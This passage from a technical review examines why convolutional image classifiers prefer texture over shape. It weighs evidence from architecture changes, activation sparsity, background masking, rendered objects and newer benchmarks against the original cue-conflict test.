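| ResNet-50 with local attention | 20.2% | 12.8% | 50.7% |

All three CORnets were texture-biased. CORnet-S, which best matched the brain, had about the same shape bias as an ordinary ResNet-50, so a network can predict brain activity relatively well without sharing the human preference for shape. CORnet-R had a higher shape bias and a higher shape match. But CORnet-S is also recurrent, and the CORnets were not trained under matched conditions, so the result is weak evidence that recurrence favors shape.

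Replacing convolution with local attention did not reduce texture bias, and the 3-point difference is too small to show that attention increased it. This is good evidence against the idea that sharing the same filter weights across the image causes the bias. Locality could still play a role, because each attention layer covered only 7 by 7 positions and the network kept ResNet-50's overall design.

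### Where shape information is lost

A network may extract information about shape in its early layers and discard it later. Hermann and Kornblith found where this information is lost by training readouts on the outputs of different layers to identify the shape and texture of cue-conflict images.

In AlexNet, readouts from every convolutional layer identified shape better than texture, though texture became easier to identify from layer to layer. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Accuracy on shape fell through the first two, while accuracy on texture held steady or rose.

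In ResNet-50, shape became harder to identify after the final average pooling. This would be expected if pooling discards the arrangement of parts, but pooling also reduces the number of values available to the readout from about 100,000 to 2,048. That reduction could explain some of the drop in accuracy, regardless of which information is lost.

ResNet-50 loses shape information through averaging, a fixed operation that training cannot change. AlexNet loses it in its fully connected layers, which retain information about position and could have learned to preserve shape. This loss results from the weights those layers learned from ImageNet's photographs and labels, so architecture alone does not explain it.

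These readouts do not show that the networks represent global shape. The test measured only whether a readout predicted the correct shape class, not whether it captured how the parts fit together, so a readout could classify a cat correctly from the contour of an ear.

### Larger filters

If small filters contribute to texture bias, larger ones should reduce it. Ding and colleagues built RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters up to 31 positions wide. The first filters of that size work on a feature map a quarter as wide as the image, so each spans 124 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image. They trained a small filter alongside each large one, which helps the network keep learning small patterns, and merged it into the large one after training.

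To measure effective receptive fields, the researchers enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the central feature of the last layer. Half of the total contribution came from this share of the image:

| | Share of the image |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% |
| RepLKNet, filters up to 13 wide | 30.2% |
| RepLKNet, filters up to 31 wide | 43.2% |

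Making a ResNet 50% deeper barely widened the area, as the $K\sqrt{L}$ rule predicts. But these enlarged images make the ResNets look more limited than they are in ordinary use. An area covering 3.2% of the enlarged image is equivalent to a square about 183 pixels wide, which would cover most of a 224-pixel image. If the width in pixels is similar for smaller images, ResNet-101 can combine distant parts of a cue-conflict image, even though it gives most weight to the middle of the area.

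The RepLKNet with the largest filters had a much higher shape bias than both ResNet-152 and a RepLKNet with 3-wide filters, whose scores were almost the same. A follow-up, *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), repeats the conclusion that enlarging the filters is enough to raise shape bias. The comparison between the two RepLKNets is the most informative because they share the same overall design, but it may not completely isolate filter size. The main version with large filters trained for 300 epochs, whereas Ding and colleagues describe training the 3-wide version for 120.

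Vision transformers can also combine distant parts of an image, but most comparisons with convolutional networks change the data or augmentation as well. Ding and colleagues compared RepLKNet, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer of similar overall design whose attention works within local windows. When both were trained on ImageNet-1K with similar recipes, RepLKNet had the higher shape bias. Cai and colleagues trained a ResNet and a transformer on the same video frames. The ResNet had the higher shape score with standard SimCLR, and the two were practically equal with DINO. These matched comparisons don't support the idea that replacing convolution with attention is enough to produce a preference for shape.

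### Keeping only the strongest responses

Instead of widening the filters, one can change which of their responses reach the next layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, took this idea from the visual cortex, where only a few cells respond strongly to any given image. For each feature, their method keeps the strongest responses across the image and sets the rest to zero:

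$$x'_c(p) = \begin{cases} x_c(p) & \text{if } |x_c(p)| \text{ is among the top } K\% \text{ for feature } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding this step to AlexNet and VGG-16 raised their shape bias considerably, even without further training. With 10% or 20% of the responses kept, their shape bias roughly matched or exceeded that of the best transformers in the benchmark. The filters were unchanged, so the networks must already have contained shape information that they normally made little use of. This agrees with the readout results.

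The researchers also generated images to match different parts of VGG-16's activity. When they left out the strongest responses, the images kept much of the texture but lost most of the recognizable structure. This suggests that strong responses mark distinctive parts of an object, while many weaker ones describe its surface. The effect varied widely between classes, though. A higher shape bias could also partly reflect worse recognition of texture.

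Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without a layer that kept 20% of the responses. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on copies given the textures of unrelated images. A third version of the network replaced all the responses kept for a feature with their average, which preserved their positions but not their individual strengths.

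| | Set 1, ordinary | Set 1, altered texture | Set 2, ordinary | Set 2, altered texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Strongest 20% kept | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Strongest 20% kept and averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Keeping only the strongest responses improved accuracy on altered textures by 6 to 7 points without lowering it on ordinary photographs. Averaging them preserved this gain in the first set but almost eliminated it in the second. The positions of strong responses therefore carry useful information about shape, but their strengths can matter too. The test measures how accurately a network classifies images with changed textures, which is an easier task than classifying images whose shape and texture conflict. It also used only ten classes, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000.

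### Spreading out a pooling window

Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, also discards exact positions. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spaced out the positions in the window to cover a wider area. They made this change to an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, and trained only its final layer on six small datasets. They also tested a version that had been trained on ImageNet with spaced-out convolutional filters.

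| | Standard | Spaced-out pooling | Spaced-out filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues classify the first four datasets as dominated by shape, because smoothing away fine detail changes their images relatively little. Spaced-out pooling improved accuracy on two of the four and reduced it on the other two, and the average barely changed. The large drop in accuracy on dog breeds shows that the network lost fine detail, but not that it gained information about shape. ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, so spacing out its pooling widened each receptive field by just four pixels.

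The spaced-out filters are better evidence, because they improved accuracy on all four of these datasets. But they reduced accuracy on dog breeds by 26.5 points, which again shows how useful fine detail is for narrow classes. The study did not include a cue-conflict test, so it cannot show whether either network preferred shape when texture indicated another class.

### The case that data cannot remove the bias

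Kayyam (2026) defends the strongest version of the architectural explanation. *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that texture bias comes from the design of feedforward convolutional networks, which process an image in a single pass. Local filters favor fine detail over long-range structure, and pooling discards the spatial relationships that define global shape. On this view, augmentation can change a network's answers but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias returns when the images change. Kayyam concludes that more data will not solve the problem and that researchers need architectures that represent how parts relate to wholes.

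Kayyam supports this with a small experiment on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so a network could learn the task from either shape or texture. The figures varied in size and position. He trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a convolutional network with sparse activity, and a multilayer perceptron, which has no local filters or pooling. Each trained on 5,000 images without augmentation, ten times from different starts.

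The networks classified almost all the images correctly when shape and texture agreed. When the textures were swapped, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse network relied more on shape than the ordinary one, but this advantage disappeared when the experiment was repeated with textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing images.

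This tests preference directly, since the two cues predicted the label equally well during training. It shows that a convolutional network can prefer texture without any influence from ImageNet, but not that convolution causes the preference. The multilayer perceptron also did better with texture alone, and Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in such a network must come from the data. Texture may be easier to extract from these images because the stripes and dots filled the figures, whereas a small circle and a small square differ in only a few pixels at this resolution.

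The comparison of single cues may also favor texture. Texture covered the whole of each texture-only image, so these images contained more texture than any training image, while the shape-only images lacked the surface texture present throughout training. In the Trifeature images, which were drawn differently, shape was easier than texture to decode from a trained AlexNet or ResNet-50. Because the preference changes with how the images are drawn, architecture alone cannot explain it.

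The results of changing the training images are harder to explain with the paper's account. Stylized images, stronger augmentation with larger crops, and the developmental schedule each raised a ResNet-50's shape bias above 60% without changing its architecture. Architecture may make texture easier to learn, but it does not prevent a convolutional network from classifying mostly by shape on the standard test. Kayyam trained none of his networks with augmentation, so his experiment cannot show that augmentation fails.

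Another difficulty is that a standard ImageNet-trained network can count as shape-biased on the kind of image he recommends. He criticizes the original cue-conflict images for having texture in the background as well as on the object, and recommends limiting it to the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* reports that removing the background texture from those images raised an ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* found that shape bias rose in every model it tested as the background texture faded.

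### Following shape without representing global form

These scores are compatible with Kayyam's view that the networks do not represent global shape. The paper's abstract, published as *Position*, argues that evidence of shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "cat" because of its pointed ears, the response counts as a shape match, even if the network does not represent how the ears, body and tail fit together. The cue-conflict test cannot distinguish this network from one that recognizes the whole outline.

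The experiments with stylized images partly address this objection, because ResNet-50 classified those images far better than BagNets limited to small patches. But an ear or a wheel can be larger than such a patch, so ResNet-50 could have done better by using larger parts of objects, without representing whole objects.

IllusionBench is a more demanding test because its local details belong to a scene rather than to the hidden object. Networks trained on style-transfer images did poorly on it, which supports the distinction between following shape and representing global form. Networks trained on the developmental schedule did better with an ordinary architecture, suggesting that changing the training images can improve at least some recognition of global form.

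Other tests could examine whether a network's representation of shape holds when the viewpoint changes. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) uses 68,200 grayscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects seen from different angles. For each image, it checks whether the image with the most similar features shows the same object, so the test does not depend on a readout trained with class labels. A network that relied on the contour of one part should have trouble when a new angle hides that part or changes its outline.

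Kayyam proposes three kinds of architecture that might represent global form better. Equivariant networks build in geometric symmetries, so turning an object changes its features in a predictable way. Capsule networks explicitly represent how parts are positioned within a whole. Recurrent networks can use feedback to join pieces of a contour or separate an object from its background. He tested none of these in his experiment, and the CORnet results show that recurrence does not guarantee even a preference for shape on the cue-conflict images.

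## How far the findings depend on the test images

Most of the evidence on causes so far comes from the same 1,200 cue-conflict images. If these images exaggerate networks' use of texture, part of the measured bias may come from the test. This would matter less if the exaggeration were equal for all networks, because the differences between them would remain. But a change in training could also alter how a network handles some peculiarity of the images, which would change its measured shape bias for reasons unrelated to shape.

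### Objections to the cue-conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticizes several features of the original experiment. Style transfer copies color and pieces of contour along with texture, so an image with the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair can contain fragments of chair outlines. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be using those fragments.

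The transferred texture also fills the background. ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image, so evidence for the texture class comes from everywhere in the image, while evidence for the shape class comes mainly from the object.

The human result may also be biased, because people answered by clicking icons of object silhouettes. This may have encouraged them to judge by shape, especially when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with those names, so the effect of the icons is unknown.

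*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, adds evidence that the two cues are not equally clear. In the study, 22 people tried to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. In some other images, such as a keyboard with elephant texture, the shape is hard to see instead. The images may therefore exaggerate both people's preference for shape and networks' preference for texture.

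Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict but depend on the other in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they removed cues instead of setting them against each other.

### Removing one cue at a time

The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday classes. They altered the photographs by shuffling tiles, smoothing and removing color, as in their comparison of everyday, medical and satellite images. Shuffling a three-by-three grid disrupted global shape, and shuffling a six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape.

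Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. The image appeared as briefly as in the original experiment, and the participant then chose a class name or "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
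| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently texture-biased and that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. The modern recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the six-by-six images without changing the architecture, so training matters a lot here too. Such training does not always help this much, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks with elaborate recipes, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy.

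Some of these figures depend on how answers were scored. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right everyday class a total probability above 50%, a threshold that did not apply to people. When they took the most probable class instead, the basic ResNet-50's figure rose from 28% to 36%, still far below the human figure.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the tile borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these bordered images and 7% on shuffled ones. The borders therefore lowered the score about half as much as shuffling did, although they also interrupt some of the object's contours. With a four-by-four grid, the network scored 81% on bordered images and 55% on shuffled ones.

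The modern recipe may have prepared ResNet-50 for this kind of damage because it includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and testing could affect their results. They also note that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it, that shape, texture and color cannot be completely separated, and that briefly shown images and 16 classes capture only part of human vision.

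### Whether local shape is another name for texture

In the original experiment, "texture" could include the outlines of many small bottles. Burgert and colleagues use the word to mean repeating patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as local shape. Their smoothing filter keeps strong edges, so it could remove a cheetah's fine hairs but leave its spots, while shuffling tiles would cut through many of the spots. A network that recognized cheetahs by their spots could therefore appear to rely on texture in the original experiment and on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' experiment.

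The size of the tiles makes the two even harder to separate. In a 224-pixel image, each tile of a six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide. The largest BagNet uses patches 33 pixels wide, which fit inside a tile at only about 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so about 2% of them would avoid crossing a tile border. Shuffling would therefore damage nearly all the evidence available to a network that ignores the arrangement of its patches. The 28% figure shows that a basic ResNet-50 needs intact areas wider than a few pixels, but not whether it uses the contours of parts or the patterns on their surfaces.

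The human results show another limit of the method. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the three-by-three grid disrupted global shape, more than any network in the table. Each tile was about 75 pixels wide and could contain a whole head or wheel, so people could recognize the object from its parts. Their result therefore doesn't show that they use global shape less than ResNet-50 does. Similarly, ResNet-50 could keep 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and still prefer texture when both cues are present.

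The experiment is evidence that ResNet-50 does not need fine surface detail to sort photographs into broad classes, but it does not overturn the finding that the network often follows the transferred texture when that texture conflicts with the object's outline. A fairer comparison would make an object's surface conflict with its outline without spreading the surface over the background.

### Removing texture from the background

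An ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias rises well above 50% when the background texture is removed from the original cue-conflict images, as the section on architecture described. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Doshi and colleagues, tested 86 models on the same kind of images and found consistent, substantial increases. Masking the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images, one of the most effective changes to training, raised it on the unmasked images.

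*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, also changed the task to resemble the one that psychologists use with children. In each trial, a network received three images: an anchor, a second image with the same shape, and a third with the same texture. The researchers compared the features that the network produced for each image just before its final classification layer. A trial counted as a shape choice if the anchor's features were more similar to those of the shape match than to those of the texture match. Every trial counted, so a network with no preference would score 50%.

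On the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. The researchers then faded the background to white in steps. Once the background was fully white, ResNet-50 showed a slight preference for shape, while an ImageNet-trained vision transformer and CLIP chose shape in 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO did so in close to 100%. The supervised networks followed a similar pattern on the ordinary classification test, so the change of task does not explain the effect of the background.

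A model may not need to recognize objects to score high on the three-image test. The shape match came from the same object photograph as the anchor, so the two outlines were identical and in the same place. Even an untrained ResNet-50 preferred shape, possibly because the outlines overlapped. But when the researchers moved the objects to random positions and changed their size, all the models still chose shape more often than texture.

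Another test used 256 images that combined 16 new shapes with 16 new textures. Shape bias was lower for these unfamiliar objects, and the untrained ResNet-50 scored near 50% when the positions varied. Trained models chose shape more often than untrained ones, so training on photographs apparently strengthened the use of shape in this test. However, the networks only had to match an outline they had just received, not name it.

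Doshi and colleagues designed a test that requires networks to use the arrangement of parts. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, with the two pictures in each pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine possible classes, a network that guessed at random would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

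An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized both pictures in 17% of pairs, and the BagNets in only 1–6%. A supervised vision transformer scored 24%, and a language-trained transformer called SigLIP scored 78%. ResNet-50 does better than chance, so it uses the arrangement of parts to some extent. Training on stylized images and keeping only the strongest responses raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images but barely improved the score on these pairs. These changes seem to make networks follow shape more often without greatly improving their recognition of whole shapes. The generated pictures also look like paintings, so a network trained on photographs could do poorly partly because the style is unfamiliar.

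### Rendered objects

Most cue-conflict images with a clean background show a flat pattern inside an outline. Real objects also have shading, which is a cue to their three-dimensional form. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues tested whether the missing shading contributes to texture bias (*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, 2026). They took 100 computer models of objects from ten classes, rendered each from 12 angles, and gave every view 100 textures on a black background. They made two versions of each image, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and one with only the textured outline.

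The table gives the shape bias of three versions of ResNet-50.

| Training images | Outline only | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 56% | 69% |
| Ordinary and stylized photographs | 58% | 72% |
| Photographs with varying blur | 59% | 70% |

All three versions favored shape, even without shading, and so did a vision transformer. Only Swin, which uses local attention, favored texture when just the outline was available. Shading raised the shape bias of every network.

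In the 2026 retest by Kim and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs had a shape bias of 37% on the usual cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained only on ordinary photographs. On the rendered objects, the two differed by only 2 or 3 points. Much of the benefit of stylized training may therefore be specific to images made by style transfer, or to images with texture in the background.

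People still recognized shapes far better than the networks did. With only the outline available, 125 students named the shape correctly 87% of the time when asked for the shape, and the texture 56% of the time when asked for the texture. The five networks classified an average of 35% of these images by shape and 27% by texture. The networks received no instructions, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because they would have reached only about 61% even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer.

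Cutler and colleagues conclude that networks rely on texture more than people do. But the networks' answers matched neither cue in about 38% of the outline-only images, so part of the gap reflects a general difficulty with these renderings. The study provides stronger evidence that people recognize shape more reliably than networks do, and weaker evidence about how strongly each group would prefer texture if free to choose either cue.

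Shading also affected people and networks differently. For typical views, people were 95% accurate with or without it. For unusual views, such as an animal from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. It raised networks' accuracy more for typical views (12 points) than for unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues suggest that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that resembles their training photographs.

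When the researchers retrained only the final layer of the vision transformer to name shapes, its accuracy on shaded objects rose from 62% to 98%. The training and test images showed the same 100 object models, which made the task easier. Still, the transformer must already have extracted enough information to separate these shapes, much as ResNet-50 had in the readout experiments in earlier sections.

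### Retesting the training strategies

These tests show that the level of shape bias depends strongly on the images. Kim and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for judging whether the causes identified so far also hold for other images. They tested 32 ResNet-50s, including a baseline trained with random crops and no other augmentation, on both the original cue-conflict images and a new set.

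The new set presents shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 source photographs in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. Each shape image shows white contours on a black background, and each texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside an object. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

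For each image, the network ranks all its possible classes, and the score depends on the rank $r$ of the correct one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct class scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. The network's "shape preference" is its score for shape images divided by the sum of its shape and texture scores. The separate scores serve the same purpose as shape match and texture match in the original test.

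The table averages the published scores of the networks in each group.

| Training strategy (number of networks) | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape preference, new images | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1) | 22% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Texture distortion (5) | 32% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Stylized or similar images (3) | 30% | 57% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive learning (3) | 24% | 57% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
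| Mixed augmentation (8) | 20% | 54% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training (12) | 52% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Texture distortion, which includes training with noise and optical blur, significantly increased the preference for shape on both sets of images. The separate scores for shape and texture strengthen this finding, because shape recognition improved considerably while texture recognition hardly changed. These methods are not identical to the color distortion, blur and noise that Hermann and colleagues tested, but the result supports their conclusion that altering surfaces during training helps a network learn about shape.

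Contrastive learning made a significant difference on the new images but not on the cue-conflict images. The three contrastive networks scored between 16% and 31% on the cue-conflict images and between 56% and 58% on the new ones. Weaker texture recognition alone would have raised shape preference from 50% to about 55%, roughly two thirds of the total increase. The networks compared were also not trained with the same augmentation, so the result does not contradict the earlier evidence that SimCLR's advantage comes from its altered images and not its objective.

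Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes computed to cause mistakes, shows the opposite pattern. On the cue-conflict images, shape bias ranged from 27% with the mildest training to 74% with some of the strongest. On the new images, adversarial training had no significant effect on shape preference, and the most strongly trained networks were worse than the baseline at recognizing both shapes and textures. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that it raised shape bias without improving recognition of rearranged objects. Adversarially trained networks may ignore texture when it conflicts with shape, but there is no sign in either test that they recognize shapes better.

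Mixed augmentation, which blends or masks parts of training photographs, significantly lowered shape bias on the cue-conflict images but raised shape preference on the new ones. Networks trained this way recognized both shape and texture much better than the baseline did. A network can therefore learn more about shape and still choose texture when the two conflict, so the low shape bias that modern training recipes produce does not necessarily mean that the networks learned less about shape.

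The new test also reverses one comparison between architectures. AlexNet had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images (26% to 22%), but a lower shape preference on the new images (39% to 50%). The new results still support the idea that wider receptive fields help with shape. Across 14 convolutional networks, the shape score was strongly correlated with the width of the receptive field (rank correlation 0.94).

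Despite these results, the new test does not replace the old one, because it never puts shape and texture in the same image. It measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, and its "preference" score compares those two abilities. A network that recognized both cues equally well would score 50% even if it always followed texture when the two conflicted. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, and the choice of classes affects the results. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the four strategies that had raised shape preference no longer had a significant effect.

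The researchers validated their test partly by checking whether its results matched their expectations about each strategy, for example that contrastive learning should favor shape and adversarial training should favor neither cue. A match is weak evidence for the test if the expectations are uncertain. The researchers also ran two of the other tests on the same networks. None of the five strategies made a significant difference with the images of Tartaglini and colleagues, and even texture distortion made no significant difference on the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues.

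None of these studies compared random crops with center crops, so the evidence that cropping contributes to texture bias still comes from the original cue-conflict images, which have texture in the background. Retesting Hermann and colleagues' four networks on masked images would require no new training and would show how much of the difference remains when the texture covers only the object.
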